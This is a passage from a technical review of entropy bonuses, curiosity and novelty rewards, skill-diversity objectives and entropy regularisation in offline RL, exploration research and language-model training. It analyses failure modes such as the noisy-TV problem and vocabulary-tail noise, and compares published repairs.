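The direct comparisons contradict the simple claim that entropy is bad for offline learning. But they also differ from the toy problem, because the diffusion method takes pessimistic estimates from a group of critics and the imitation method has no task reward to overestimate. Neither tests an unprotected critic on a realistic dataset while changing only α, so they can't show how often the toy problem's failure happens in practice.

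### Replacing the uniform policy with the data

The similarity that Hussing and colleagues wanted between runs comes from a property of the entropy bonus that also explains many of the repairs. The bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from the uniform policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution π is from another distribution μ:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/μ(a))

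If μ is uniform, this equals a constant minus the entropy of π. A designer can instead set μ to the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the dataset. The best policy then has

π(a) proportional to μ(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

so an action that the data almost never contains gets almost no probability unless its estimate is enormous. In the ten-action example, suppose the behaviour policy chose each unsupported action once in a thousand times and otherwise chose evenly among the other three. With α still at 0.5, the new policy puts 0.5% of its probability on unsupported actions instead of 61%. The entropy bonus hasn't gone away. Written out, the negative of the KL penalty is α times the entropy plus α times the average of ln μ(a), and the second part charges the policy for every unlikely action.

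BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) uses penalties of this kind. They measure how much the policy's action probabilities differ from those in the data, but the critic's reliability depends on whether the data covers an action at all. Suppose 5% of the recorded actions in some state are good and the rest are bad. A policy that always takes the good action stays within the data, yet its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is ln 20, or about 3.0. A policy that copies the data but moves 1% of its probability onto an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the behaviour policy has a divergence of only 0.08.

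BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) restricts the candidates instead. It trains a generative model on the dataset, samples many plausible actions from it, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This can still favour actions whose value is overestimated, but only ones that resemble recorded actions. BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) compares samples from the policy and the dataset to try to keep the policy within the range of recorded actions without copying their proportions. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) object in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this relies on a property of the comparison that researchers have observed with small samples but not established in general.

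Wu and colleagues' own method, SPOT, starts from the rule that the policy may take an action only if its probability density under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold. This rule may exclude the best action. If excluding actions reduces the value by at most δ in a single Bellman update, the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ at a discount factor of 0.99. The practical algorithm is less strict. It estimates the density with a second network and penalises the policy for low average density across the dataset, so high density in one state can offset low density in another. They built SPOT on TD3, an algorithm without an entropy bonus, partly because TD3 had shown strong resistance to overestimation in offline learning.

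### Lowering the doubtful estimates or never using them

CQL (conservative Q-learning) leaves the policy free and changes the critic. Alongside the usual error, training minimises

ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions

The first term covers all actions and depends most on the highest estimates, so minimising it pushes those down. The second term pushes the estimates back up for recorded actions but not for unsupported ones.

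If the policy also has an entropy bonus, it can still choose bad actions often even when the critic's estimates are correct. At α = 0.5 in the ten-action example, correcting the seven estimates from 0.8 to their true value of 0 still leaves 24% of the probability on those actions. The estimates would have to fall to about −1 to bring this down to 4%. A designer who keeps a large bonus therefore needs a critic that underestimates these actions, but Wu and colleagues point out that too much pessimism can hold performance back.

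Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by training the critic only on recorded actions. It fits a value for each state to the estimates for the recorded actions, and penalises values that are too low more heavily than values that are too high. This moves the fitted value towards the estimates for the better recorded actions without searching over unrecorded ones. The policy then learns to imitate the dataset, giving each action a weight that grows exponentially with how far its estimate exceeds the state's value. A temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the best actions, so IQL can still produce a random policy, but it learns that policy from reweighted recorded actions.

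Ensemble methods treat disagreement between critics as a sign that data is missing. SAC-N trains N critics from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their estimates in the Bellman target. The estimates tend to be close together near the data and spread out away from it, so the lowest estimate falls furthest below the average for unsupported actions. SAC-N needs hundreds of critics on some tasks. EDAC needs far fewer because it adds a training term that makes the critics' estimates change in different directions as the action moves away from the recorded one. Both methods keep SAC's entropy bonus.

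QED uses the same signal for the opposite purpose, making the policy more random where its critics disagree. This is reasonable when the system can collect data there to settle the disagreement. With a fixed dataset, this approach would shift probability toward the places where the estimates are least accurate.

Rezaeifar and colleagues reverse an exploration method in a similar way. Their offline method subtracts a novelty bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and action instead of adding it, hence "anti-exploration". Where to subtract it turns out to matter a good deal. The obvious choice is to take it off the reward, which gives a target of

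r − b(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′)

where b is the novelty bonus. But (s, a) always comes from the dataset, so its novelty is close to zero and the subtraction does almost nothing. The method therefore subtracts the bonus for the next action, which the algorithm chooses and which may be unsupported:

r + γ (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

The two versions would lead to the same policies if the critic had exact values for every state and action. Their policies differ only because the critic learns from limited data.

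The method also depends on a novelty measure that distinguishes recorded actions from others. A popular measure, random network distillation, scores novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network, but it didn't separate them well enough. Rezaeifar and colleagues instead trained a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded state-action pairs, and used its reconstruction error as the bonus. With that measure, the method was competitive with the best offline methods of the time on D4RL's locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. They also show that the method is a limiting case of the KL penalty from the previous section, where the behaviour policy is derived from the novelty scores and the temperature goes to zero. In that limit the entropy bonus disappears, leaving the penalty for unfamiliar actions.

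### Removing the bonus

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues at Meta (2023) used CQL to tune the couple of dozen parameters of a formula that bids for advertising space. CQL for continuous actions normally inherits SAC's entropy bonus, but they removed it from the critic's objective. They argued that the bonus promotes exploration and that, because their data came from a fixed policy, "maximizing policy entropy in this case is not meaningful".

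The data came from about 200,000 week-long campaigns, in which the existing formula ran with a little random noise added to its bids. The noise reduced performance by about 0.5%, which was close to the most the company would accept. In two large live trials, the tuned formula beat the original by 0.17% and 0.16%, and both gains were statistically significant.

The trials show that the method as a whole worked, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the bonus. Korenkevych and colleagues also changed several other things, including how CQL samples the actions it penalises, and they report no comparison with the bonus left in. Better evidence for removing it comes from online learning, where Yu and colleagues found that SAC usually did as well or better without the bonus in its critic.

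Removing the bonus also does not fix the maximisation problem. In the team's simulator, training without the bonus was still unstable when the CQL penalty was weak. A penalty weight of 1.0 kept the policy almost unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 gave steady gains of more than 0.5%.

### When trials follow the dataset

The argument changes if the policy will later act, because putting probability on an unsupported action means the policy may try it, and the result can correct the critic. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *EXPO*, using robot tasks that reward only success.

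EXPO uses two policies. The large one, a diffusion model in the paper's tests, learns by imitation and is never trained to maximise the critic's estimates. The small one proposes edits to the large policy's actions and learns from the critic with an entropy bonus. A fixed limit on the size of each edit keeps the edited actions near ones that the large policy would produce. EXPO samples several original and edited actions and uses the one with the highest estimate both to act and to compute the Bellman target.

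For small or narrow datasets, they added a variant that puts an entropy bonus in the target as well. It picks randomly among the candidate actions, favoring those with higher estimates, instead of always taking the one with the highest. They tested both versions on a task in which a robot arm fits a tool onto a square peg, using subsets of the demonstrations and then a million steps of practice. The final success rate depended strongly on the quality of the demonstrations without the extra entropy, but with it, even a dataset from which plain imitation succeeded less than 10% of the time led to a nearly perfect policy.

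This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with three random seeds. The variant also changes both the target and how the system picks actions, so the bonus may not explain the whole result. The paper is also inconsistent about the target. Its formula includes the entropy term, but an implementation note says that this version turns it off.

Dong and colleagues' result is consistent with the toy problem, in which the same kind of randomness ruined the policy, because EXPO had a million steps of practice that could reveal which estimates were wrong. It also kept its edits close to imitated actions, a form of support constraint. A designer therefore has a reason to keep some entropy during online practice that doesn't apply when the policy must be deployed straight from the dataset. The same distinction will matter for language models, where a reward model can also be wrong about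 responses unlike those it was trained on.

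## Novelty and skill-diversity rewards: noise and useless behaviour

A robot that only jitters on the spot soon stops earning a novelty reward, though it can keep earning an entropy bonus. But a novelty reward measures how new something is and doesn't measure whether it is worth finding. A robot can therefore keep earning the reward by watching a screen of random noise, which almost never shows the same picture twice, or by moving into thousands of new poses without learning to walk.

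### Paying an agent for its prediction errors

Curiosity is a common novelty reward. The agent trains a second network to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. The error is larger in unfamiliar places than in places the agent has visited often, so the policy learns to go to unfamiliar ones.

Training agents on curiosity alone works surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, without giving the agents the game score. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive. Agents with one version of the reward outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates patterns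 that are harder to predict, so the curious agent collects points as a by-product. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits these games because game designers built them so that players see new things as they progress. Where novelty and progress aren't linked, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

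Randomness causes a more basic problem when the reward is prediction error. Suppose a button makes a screen show 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, so the error is always 0.25, however often the agent presses the button. In a corridor, by contrast, the error might be 1 on the first visit and halve with each later visit. The corridor then gives less reward than the button from the fourth visit onwards, and no more than 2 in total, whereas pressing the button forever is worth 25 with a discount factor of 0.99.

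Some curiosity rewards equal −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to what actually happened. For the coin-flip screen, this reward averages ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of the coin flip. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the average reward for any transition equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can find.

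If the screen alternated between 0 and 1, the network would learn the pattern and the reward would fall to zero. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can remove it and aleatoric otherwise. Plain curiosity rewards both equally. It also rewards errors that persist because the network is too weak to learn a real pattern.

Noise can also produce much larger rewards than ordinary events. Researchers often shrink Atari images to 84 by 84 pixels. If every pixel took a random brightness between 0 and 1, the best possible prediction would have an average squared error of 1/12 per pixel, or 588 over the whole image. A four-pixel white ball moving across a black background could cause an error of at most 8, even if the network predicted it in entirely the wrong place.

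### Televisions in mazes

Burda and colleagues didn't notice this problem in their games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent starts in the one furthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone didn't find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

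Predicting raw pixels had worked badly in the games, so the network predicted a compressed description of the next image instead. In one version, a network with random, frozen weights produced the description. The other used inverse-dynamics features, which come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, so they should keep only what the agent can affect.

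The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. This is the standard demonstration of the noisy-TV problem.

The inverse-dynamics features can filter out a television that changes by itself, because its picture doesn't help predict the agent's action. But when the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is good evidence that it pressed the button, so training encourages the features to keep information about the screen.

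Random network distillation (RND), the novelty measure that worked poorly in offline learning, should be safer here because its target, a fixed network's output for the current state, isn't random. The prediction error should fall once the agent has seen enough of the noise, but a noisy screen can show so many different pictures that this may take a very long time.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much noise reduces an agent's success rate. In a four-room maze, they added a coordinate to the agent's observations that took a new random value at every step in one room and stayed at zero elsewhere. They compared PPO plus an RND reward with SGCRL, which has no separate novelty reward and moves towards states whose learned descriptions resemble the goal's. Without noise, PPO with RND succeeded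 90% of the time and SGCRL 98%. The noise cut success by about 11% for PPO with RND and about 8% for SGCRL.

That gap is too small to show much, especially since SGCRL, which had no novelty reward, lost nearly as much. The time spent in the noisy room is better evidence. PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as long there as SGCRL, and it kept doing so after finding the goal.

The noise also made a common measure of exploration misleading. Bastankhah and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the plain maze, PPO with RND visited 82% of the 121 cells. With the noise, the grid also divided up the random coordinate, which raised the total to 371 cells, and the agent visited 91% of them. The grid's layout implies that 275 of the 371 cells were in the noisy room. A designer who tracked only coverage would have seen an improvement, even though the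 success rate fell.

A novelty reward can be worse than none. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) built a maze in which the agent carries the television with it and can look at white noise at any time. Plain PPO, with no novelty reward, averaged a return of about 0.85 out of a possible 1, and RND did worse. The researchers report that their own method reached 0.9, about 25% better than RND, so RND must have averaged roughly 0.72.

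### A trap that was already in the game

These televisions are all artificial, but the problem can also arise when nobody has set out to create it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car enters a new maze, the banks reappear in random places. The player can also drop dynamite, and the agent can't predict when it will explode.

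An agent trained only on curiosity with inverse-dynamics features learned to drive its car in and out of the mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite. Its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, while the average amount of maze the car covered per episode fell sharply. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues repaired the curiosity reward, the car covered more of the maze but scored badly.

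So the score isn't a reliable measure of exploration in Bank Heist, yet researchers have often used game scores to measure how well a curious agent explores, including in later work on this game.

### Repairs that try to ignore noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the reward. Their network predicts the next observation and also a variance, σ², which says how far off it expects the prediction to be. In its simplest form, training minimises

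error²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term gives the network a reason to raise the variance where its errors are large, and the second stops it from raising the variance everywhere. The minimum is where σ² equals the average squared error. The reward is then

error² − η σ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the coin-flip screen, the network learns a variance of 0.25, and with η at 1 the reward is zero.

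Nothing in the data shows which errors come from noise. A network that hasn't yet learned how a new corridor works also makes large errors there, and it can lower its loss by predicting a high variance instead of learning the corridor. The reward would then disappear in a place worth exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate the two kinds of error cleanly, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is what the reward is meant to lead the agent to. The choice of η also matters. They set it to 2 for Mario and Space Invaders, and at that value an agent with an accurate variance estimate would receive a reward of −0.25 for each press at the coin-flip screen.

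Still, the repair worked in their tests. In mazes of four and six rooms, a switchable television greatly reduced the number of states visited by agents with ordinary curiosity, but it hardly affected agents with the repaired version. The repaired version also did best on Mario and Space Invaders with a television added. Without the television, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better, which the researchers attributed to their method's reliance on raw pixels.

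*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating the noise by explaining each outcome after the fact. Someone who bets on a die can't predict whether they will win, but they can explain the result once they know which number came up. Similarly, after each transition, one network looks at what happened and produces a hindsight code, and another uses the code, along with the earlier state and action, to reconstruct the outcome. The agent earns a reward for the reconstruction error. For the coin-flip screen, the code only has to record which digit came up, and the error falls to zero.

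An obvious way to cheat is to copy the whole outcome into the code, which would make the reconstruction perfect everywhere and leave the agent no reason to explore. To prevent this, a second part of the reward and training loss measures how much the code reveals about the earlier state and action. The code can contain the result of a coin flip without penalty, because the result is independent of where the agent was and what it did, but copying the layout of a corridor is penalised because the layout depends on where the agent is.

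Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method. In a maze where doing nothing filled the screen with random pixels, the original immediately got stuck doing nothing, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without the noise. They also tested both versions in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, using sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Trained on curiosity alone, the original made no progress, while the version with hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well.

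The differences are large, but each of these results comes from three runs, and a broader test on ten hard Atari games used only one run per game. The researchers also report much better scores on Bank Heist, but these are harder to interpret because Mavor-Parker and colleagues had already shown that an agent can score well in that game by staying in the trap.

Le and colleagues' fix is a surprise memory, which stores the agent's past prediction errors and trains another network to reconstruct them. The agent earns a reward only when an error is hard to reconstruct, so even a large error brings little reward if the memory can reproduce it. They argue that for pure noise the network can learn to pass its input through unchanged. That would remove the reward for noise, but the fix works only if the network doesn't learn to pass everything else through too.

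### Paying for learning instead of error

The coin-flip screen keeps producing errors, but the agent never gets any better at predicting it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, therefore pay for improvement. Their method, learning-progress monitoring (LPM), uses the reward

expected ln error before the last update − ln error now

where the error is the mean squared error of the prediction. A corridor whose error falls from 1 to 0.5 earns 0.693. The screen has an error of 0.25 before and after, so it earns nothing.

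To calculate the first term, the method uses a second network that learns from recent records what error to expect in each situation, instead of keeping an old copy of the prediction network. Hou and colleagues show that comparing single models can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, and that taking an expectation avoids this under their assumptions, which include simple bell-curve noise.

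Because the reward uses logarithms, halving an error earns the same 0.693 whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. So the agent can earn as much by refining its predictions of a trivial detail as by learning the layout of a new room, if both errors shrink by the same percentage. The researchers don't discuss this side effect.

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with other methods on a version of MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 position-and-speed combinations that each agent reached, averaged over five runs. The ensemble method trains several prediction networks and rewards the agent for disagreement between them. On the coin-flip screen, the networks should all eventually predict 0.5 and stop disagreeing.

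| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Variance subtracted (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity fell from nearly the best result to the worst when noise was added, which fits the explanation that its features retain any noise the agent can switch on. LPM lost the least, but it covered much less than the ensemble when there was no noise. Its lead with noise is also uncertain because its results varied by about 15 points between runs. The variance-subtraction method did poorly even without noise, unlike in its designers' own tests, possibly because competitors rarely tune a method as carefully as its designers do.

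LPM's results in a three-room 3D maze are similar. Of the maze's 2,176 states, LPM visited more than any other method did with a noisy wall (1,434) and with noise that the agent could trigger (1,340). Without noise, a rival method visited slightly more states in Hou and colleagues' own figures (1,276 against about 1,269), although they write that LPM had the highest coverage in all the environments. LPM's advantage therefore seems to be specific to noise, and a designer whose environment is mostly predictable may do better with another method.

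### New and learnable, but still useless

All of these repairs depend on whether the agent can learn to predict something, not on whether it matters to the task. Bastankhah and colleagues also tested this, by adding a third, non-random dimension to their four-room maze. The agent could move freely along it, but never needed to, because the start and the goal both lay at zero on the new axis. PPO with RND visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, compared with 40% for SGCRL. The paper doesn't give success rates for this test, so the result shows wasted exploration but not how much it hurt performance.

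A noise filter can't fix this, because moving along the extra dimension has predictable results. The agent must still learn those results, so a reward for learning progress would also encourage this movement, at least until the agent had learned them.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, an evolutionary method that ignores the goal while searching and favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier ones. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it ends up. This can work better than rewarding closeness to the goal, because dead ends can lie close to the goal in a straight line. In a small maze, the search eventually uses up the dead ends and has to try other routes. Researchers found that in an open space it may not run out of useless new behaviours.

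That argument depends on the maze being enclosed by an outer wall. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with an opening in the wall, and there novelty search seldom found the goal, because a robot that got out could keep reaching new places. A maze 20 units across contains 400 unit squares, while a robot that can travel 100 units in any direction across open ground can reach about 31,400. A search spread evenly over those squares would put only about 1% of its effort into the maze. A minimal criterion, such as requiring the robot to stay inside, would restore the limit, but the designer has to know what to require.

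### Skills that only a classifier can tell apart

A diversity reward compares behaviours with each other instead of with past experience. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used one to train robots to learn a set of skills without any task reward. The method, DIAYN, gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each episode. A classifier predicts the number from the states the robot visits, and the policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is correct.

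The objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

where S is the state, A the action and Z the skill. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards skills that lead to recognisably different states. The second is an entropy bonus for random actions. The third removes credit for skills that can be told apart by their actions alone, because an action might have no visible effect, such as pushing harder against a wall. The whole expression equals

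H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

In practice the policy gets an ordinary entropy bonus plus a reward at each step of

ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where q is the classifier's probability for the right skill and p is the probability of choosing that skill at random. With 50 equally likely skills, a classifier that is guessing gives a reward of zero and one that is certain gives ln 50, or about 3.91. No skill can ever earn more than that per step.

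But a robot can reach this maximum by standing still. Suppose it holds one joint at a different angle for each of its 50 skills, with the angles one degree apart, so that all the poses fit within 49 degrees. If random actions make the joint wobble with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a classifier that picks the nearest pose will be wrong less than once in a million steps. The robot gets practically the full reward, although a person watching might not notice any difference between neighbouring skills.

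Running in 50 directions would earn less than holding 50 different poses. All the runs start from the same spot, so the classifier can't tell them apart at first. If the first 20 of 100 steps earn nothing as a result, each skill earns at most 80 × 3.91, or about 313. A robot that needs two steps to get into its pose earns about 383. Mutual information depends on whether the classifier can detect a difference, not on how large the difference is. The entropy bonus pushes the skills apart only as far as needed to distinguish them despite the wobble.

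This is a fault in the objective, since even a perfect critic would prefer the poses in this example, but training won't necessarily find them. Eysenbach and colleagues report that simulated robots learned to walk and jump, and that in several benchmark environments one of the learned skills solved the task even though the policy had never received the task reward. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) reports a similar result with a different diversity reward, which produced hopping and walking in a one-legged and a two-legged robot without any task reward.

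The second result may be partly due to the simulation's rules. The standard versions of those two tasks end an episode when the robot falls, and the paper mentions changing only the reward. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal from their experiments because it can reveal information about the real task. If falling cuts off the diversity reward, the robot has an incentive to stay upright that doesn't come from diversity itself.

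Later methods change what counts as different. The designers of LSD (Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery) argue that mutual information usually favours static skills over moving ones. Their method gives each skill a direction z and pays the policy at each step for

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where φ is a learned map from states to points, s is the current state and s′ the next. Over an episode the steps add up to the distance between the first and last points along the direction z. The crucial restriction is that φ can't place two states further apart than they really are. A pose that differs from the starting one by 0.01 units can therefore earn at most 0.01, whereas a journey of 10 units can earn up to 10.

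But this depends on the units of the state. Distances in metres and changes in joint angle have no natural common scale. With camera images, the distance between two states may have little to do with how far the robot has moved, since a flickering screen can change more pixels than walking across the room does.

METRA, a successor to LSD, measures distance in time instead. Its map can't place two states more than 1 apart if the agent can move from one to the other in one step. A pose that takes two steps to reach can therefore earn at most 2, while a run of 100 steps can earn up to 100. This also limits the reward from a noisy television, because if any picture can follow any other, the map must keep them all within 1 of each other. In the METRA paper's experiments, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learned varied ways of moving from camera images alone.

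Neither method measures whether reaching a place is useful. If a room has a door on one side and an empty plain on the other, a robot that walks across the plain can receive as much reward as one that goes through the door. The designer has to include the task in the objective to favour the door, for example by rewarding diversity only among policies whose return is already close to the best.

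## Language models: entropy bonuses that produce noise and longer text

A language model can collect an entropy bonus just by giving a little probability to tokens that make no sense in context, whereas a robot has to reach a new place or take up a new pose to collect a novelty or diversity reward. At most points in a text, nearly every token in the model's vocabulary would make no sense. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, checked this for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, and found that on average fewer than five had a probability above one in a million.

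### The arithmetic of a large vocabulary

Suppose one token is right and earns a reward of 1, all the others earn nothing, and α is 0.1. In the exponential formula from the first section, the right token has weight e^10, or about 22,026, and each wrong token has weight 1. With three wrong tokens, the best policy picks the right one 99.99% of the time. With 152,063 wrong tokens, it picks the right one about 13% of the time, because each wrong token is still very unlikely but together they have 87% of the probability.

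Length adds to the problem because a language model usually gets one reward per response but an entropy bonus at every token. Designers often reward the average entropy per token instead, but this doesn't cancel the effect of length in GRPO, because the standard formula also divides the reward term by length. The balance between the two is therefore roughly what it would be if the model received the full reward once and the full bonus at every token.

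A model can also earn the bonus more easily from noise than from real alternatives. If it chooses evenly between two ways of solving a problem, it earns 0.693 nats once. If it moves 1% of its probability from the right token to the rest of the vocabulary, spread evenly, it earns about 0.175 nats and can do so at every token. Four such tokens earn more than the choice of method, and doing this throughout a 4,000-token response would earn about 700 nats.

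Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, describe what such a leak does to a long answer. If the policy puts a total probability of e on invalid tokens at each step, the chance that a response of T tokens contains none of them is

(1 − e)^T

With e at 0.001 and T at 4,000, that is about 2%. The formula gives too low a figure, because one stray word doesn't always ruin an argument and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

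The formula also suggests why the failure can be so sudden. Suppose a response earns 1 if it contains no invalid token and nothing otherwise. While e is tiny, leaking slightly more probability costs more reward than it brings in bonus. Once most responses have already failed, there is little reward left to lose, and more leaking pays. For 4,000 tokens, that point comes at an e of about 0.1% if α is 0.001, and about 0.06% if α is 0.005. With α at 0.1, leaking pays from the start. (This assumes an even leak and no recovery from errors, so the exact thresholds mean little.)

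Hu and colleagues attribute the noise to the logarithm in the entropy formula, whose magnitude is largest for the least likely tokens. They acknowledge that the actual training update also depends on how likely a token is. The bonus changes the network's raw score for a token in proportion to −p(ln p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. This change is tiny for a token with a one-in-a-billion probability and grows as the token becomes more likely, so the noise builds slowly at first and then accelerates.

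### A narrow range of coefficients

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two different entropy bonus coefficients. Nothing dramatic happened at 0.001. At 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40 of a run that would normally last 714 steps.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the exploded model a competition problem. Before training, nearly all the probability for the first token was on a few sensible openings. Afterwards it was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. The response was largely meaningless too. In the original model, only a few positions had high entropy, typically words such as "Once" or "Then" that steer the argument, but in the exploded model almost every position did. They suggest that the effect compounds, with each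 odd token making the next one harder to predict.

The coefficient of 0.001 was safe but achieved little. Entropy still collapsed, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. Any useful range therefore lay within a factor of five.

The range also depends on the problems. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, one of hard competition problems and one of school arithmetic. A larger coefficient made responses longer on both, but it raised test accuracy on the competition problems and lowered it on the arithmetic. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both datasets and length rose sharply. Longer responses alone therefore don't show whether the bonus is helping.

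Part of the extra length may arise because a policy that spreads its probability over more tokens is less likely to choose the end token where a response would normally stop. A policy that picked uniformly from 152,064 tokens would choose the end token so rarely that 98% of responses would still be running after 3,000 tokens. Entropy bonuses can therefore lengthen responses without rewarding length directly, as some reward schemes do.

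To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues varied the maximum response length for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. One of their tasks was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped at the 32-token limit but no longer helped at 512. On competition mathematics, small coefficients helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried did harm at limits of 4,096 tokens and above.

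Such tests probably understate how noisy the models had become. Huang and colleagues tested with top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, in this case 0.7. If the right token has a probability of 0.99, the 1% on other tokens has no effect on the score. During training, the model samples from the whole vocabulary, so those other tokens do get into the responses it learns from. Because top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens, a 30-point loss means that more than a small amount of probability had moved to wrong tokens.

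The most direct evidence against the tail comes from Hu and colleagues, who changed only which tokens the bonus covered. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and tested it on AIME 2024. Accuracy was 57.92% without a bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.13% with the same bonus limited to likely tokens. Removing the tail undid the damage, but it left the model no better than it was without any bonus. The benchmark has 30 problems and each result comes from a single training run, so the five-point loss is suggestive rather than firm. (Their description mentions eight attempts per problem, but two of these figures aren't possible averages of eight attempts at 30 problems. All three would fit 32 attempts.)

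### Paying only for plausible tokens

If the tail of unlikely tokens causes the problem, an obvious fix is to exclude it from the entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues call their version trust region entropy, or TRE. One variant, TRE-P, takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy from them. If a single token has more than 99% of the probability, the set contains only that token and the bonus is zero. The other variant, TRE-K, always uses the K most likely tokens, and K = 2 worked best.

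TRE-K rewards the model for giving probability to a second token even when only one makes sense. This can also make the unlikely tokens in the tail more probable. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its raw score. Suppose the top two tokens have scores of 10 and 2. The bonus pushes these scores together, and if they met at 6, the tokens outside the pair would have about 27 times their former share of the probability, although the bonus never rewarded them. During training on Countdown, the average probability of TRE-K's top token fell to about 0.67, while TRE-P's recovered from an early dip and settled near 0.9.

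Compared with no bonus, TRE-P raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.24 points on competition mathematics and 2.84 on Countdown. Another method, KL-Cov, raised it by 1.19 and 2.38 points without rewarding entropy. KL-Cov restrains the updates most likely to make the model overconfident.

TRE's largest gain was on a third task, general helpfulness, where TRE-P raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.88. The same reward model supplied both the training reward and the test score, and its scores ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so the average response was close to the top of the scale. Huang and colleagues explicitly leave reward hacking out of their study. The higher score could mean that the responses were better, or that the policy found responses the reward model overrates, much as an offline policy finds actions its critic overrates.

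Jiang and colleagues narrow the bonus further in a method called SIREN. The bonus counts only the most likely tokens, and only at the positions where entropy is highest within the response. With only these two restrictions, entropy still rose far too high at a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value that had been safe for the ordinary bonus, and average accuracy was 30.6%. One likely reason is that the set of likely tokens grows as the policy becomes less certain, so the bonus starts to cover tokens that it used to exclude.

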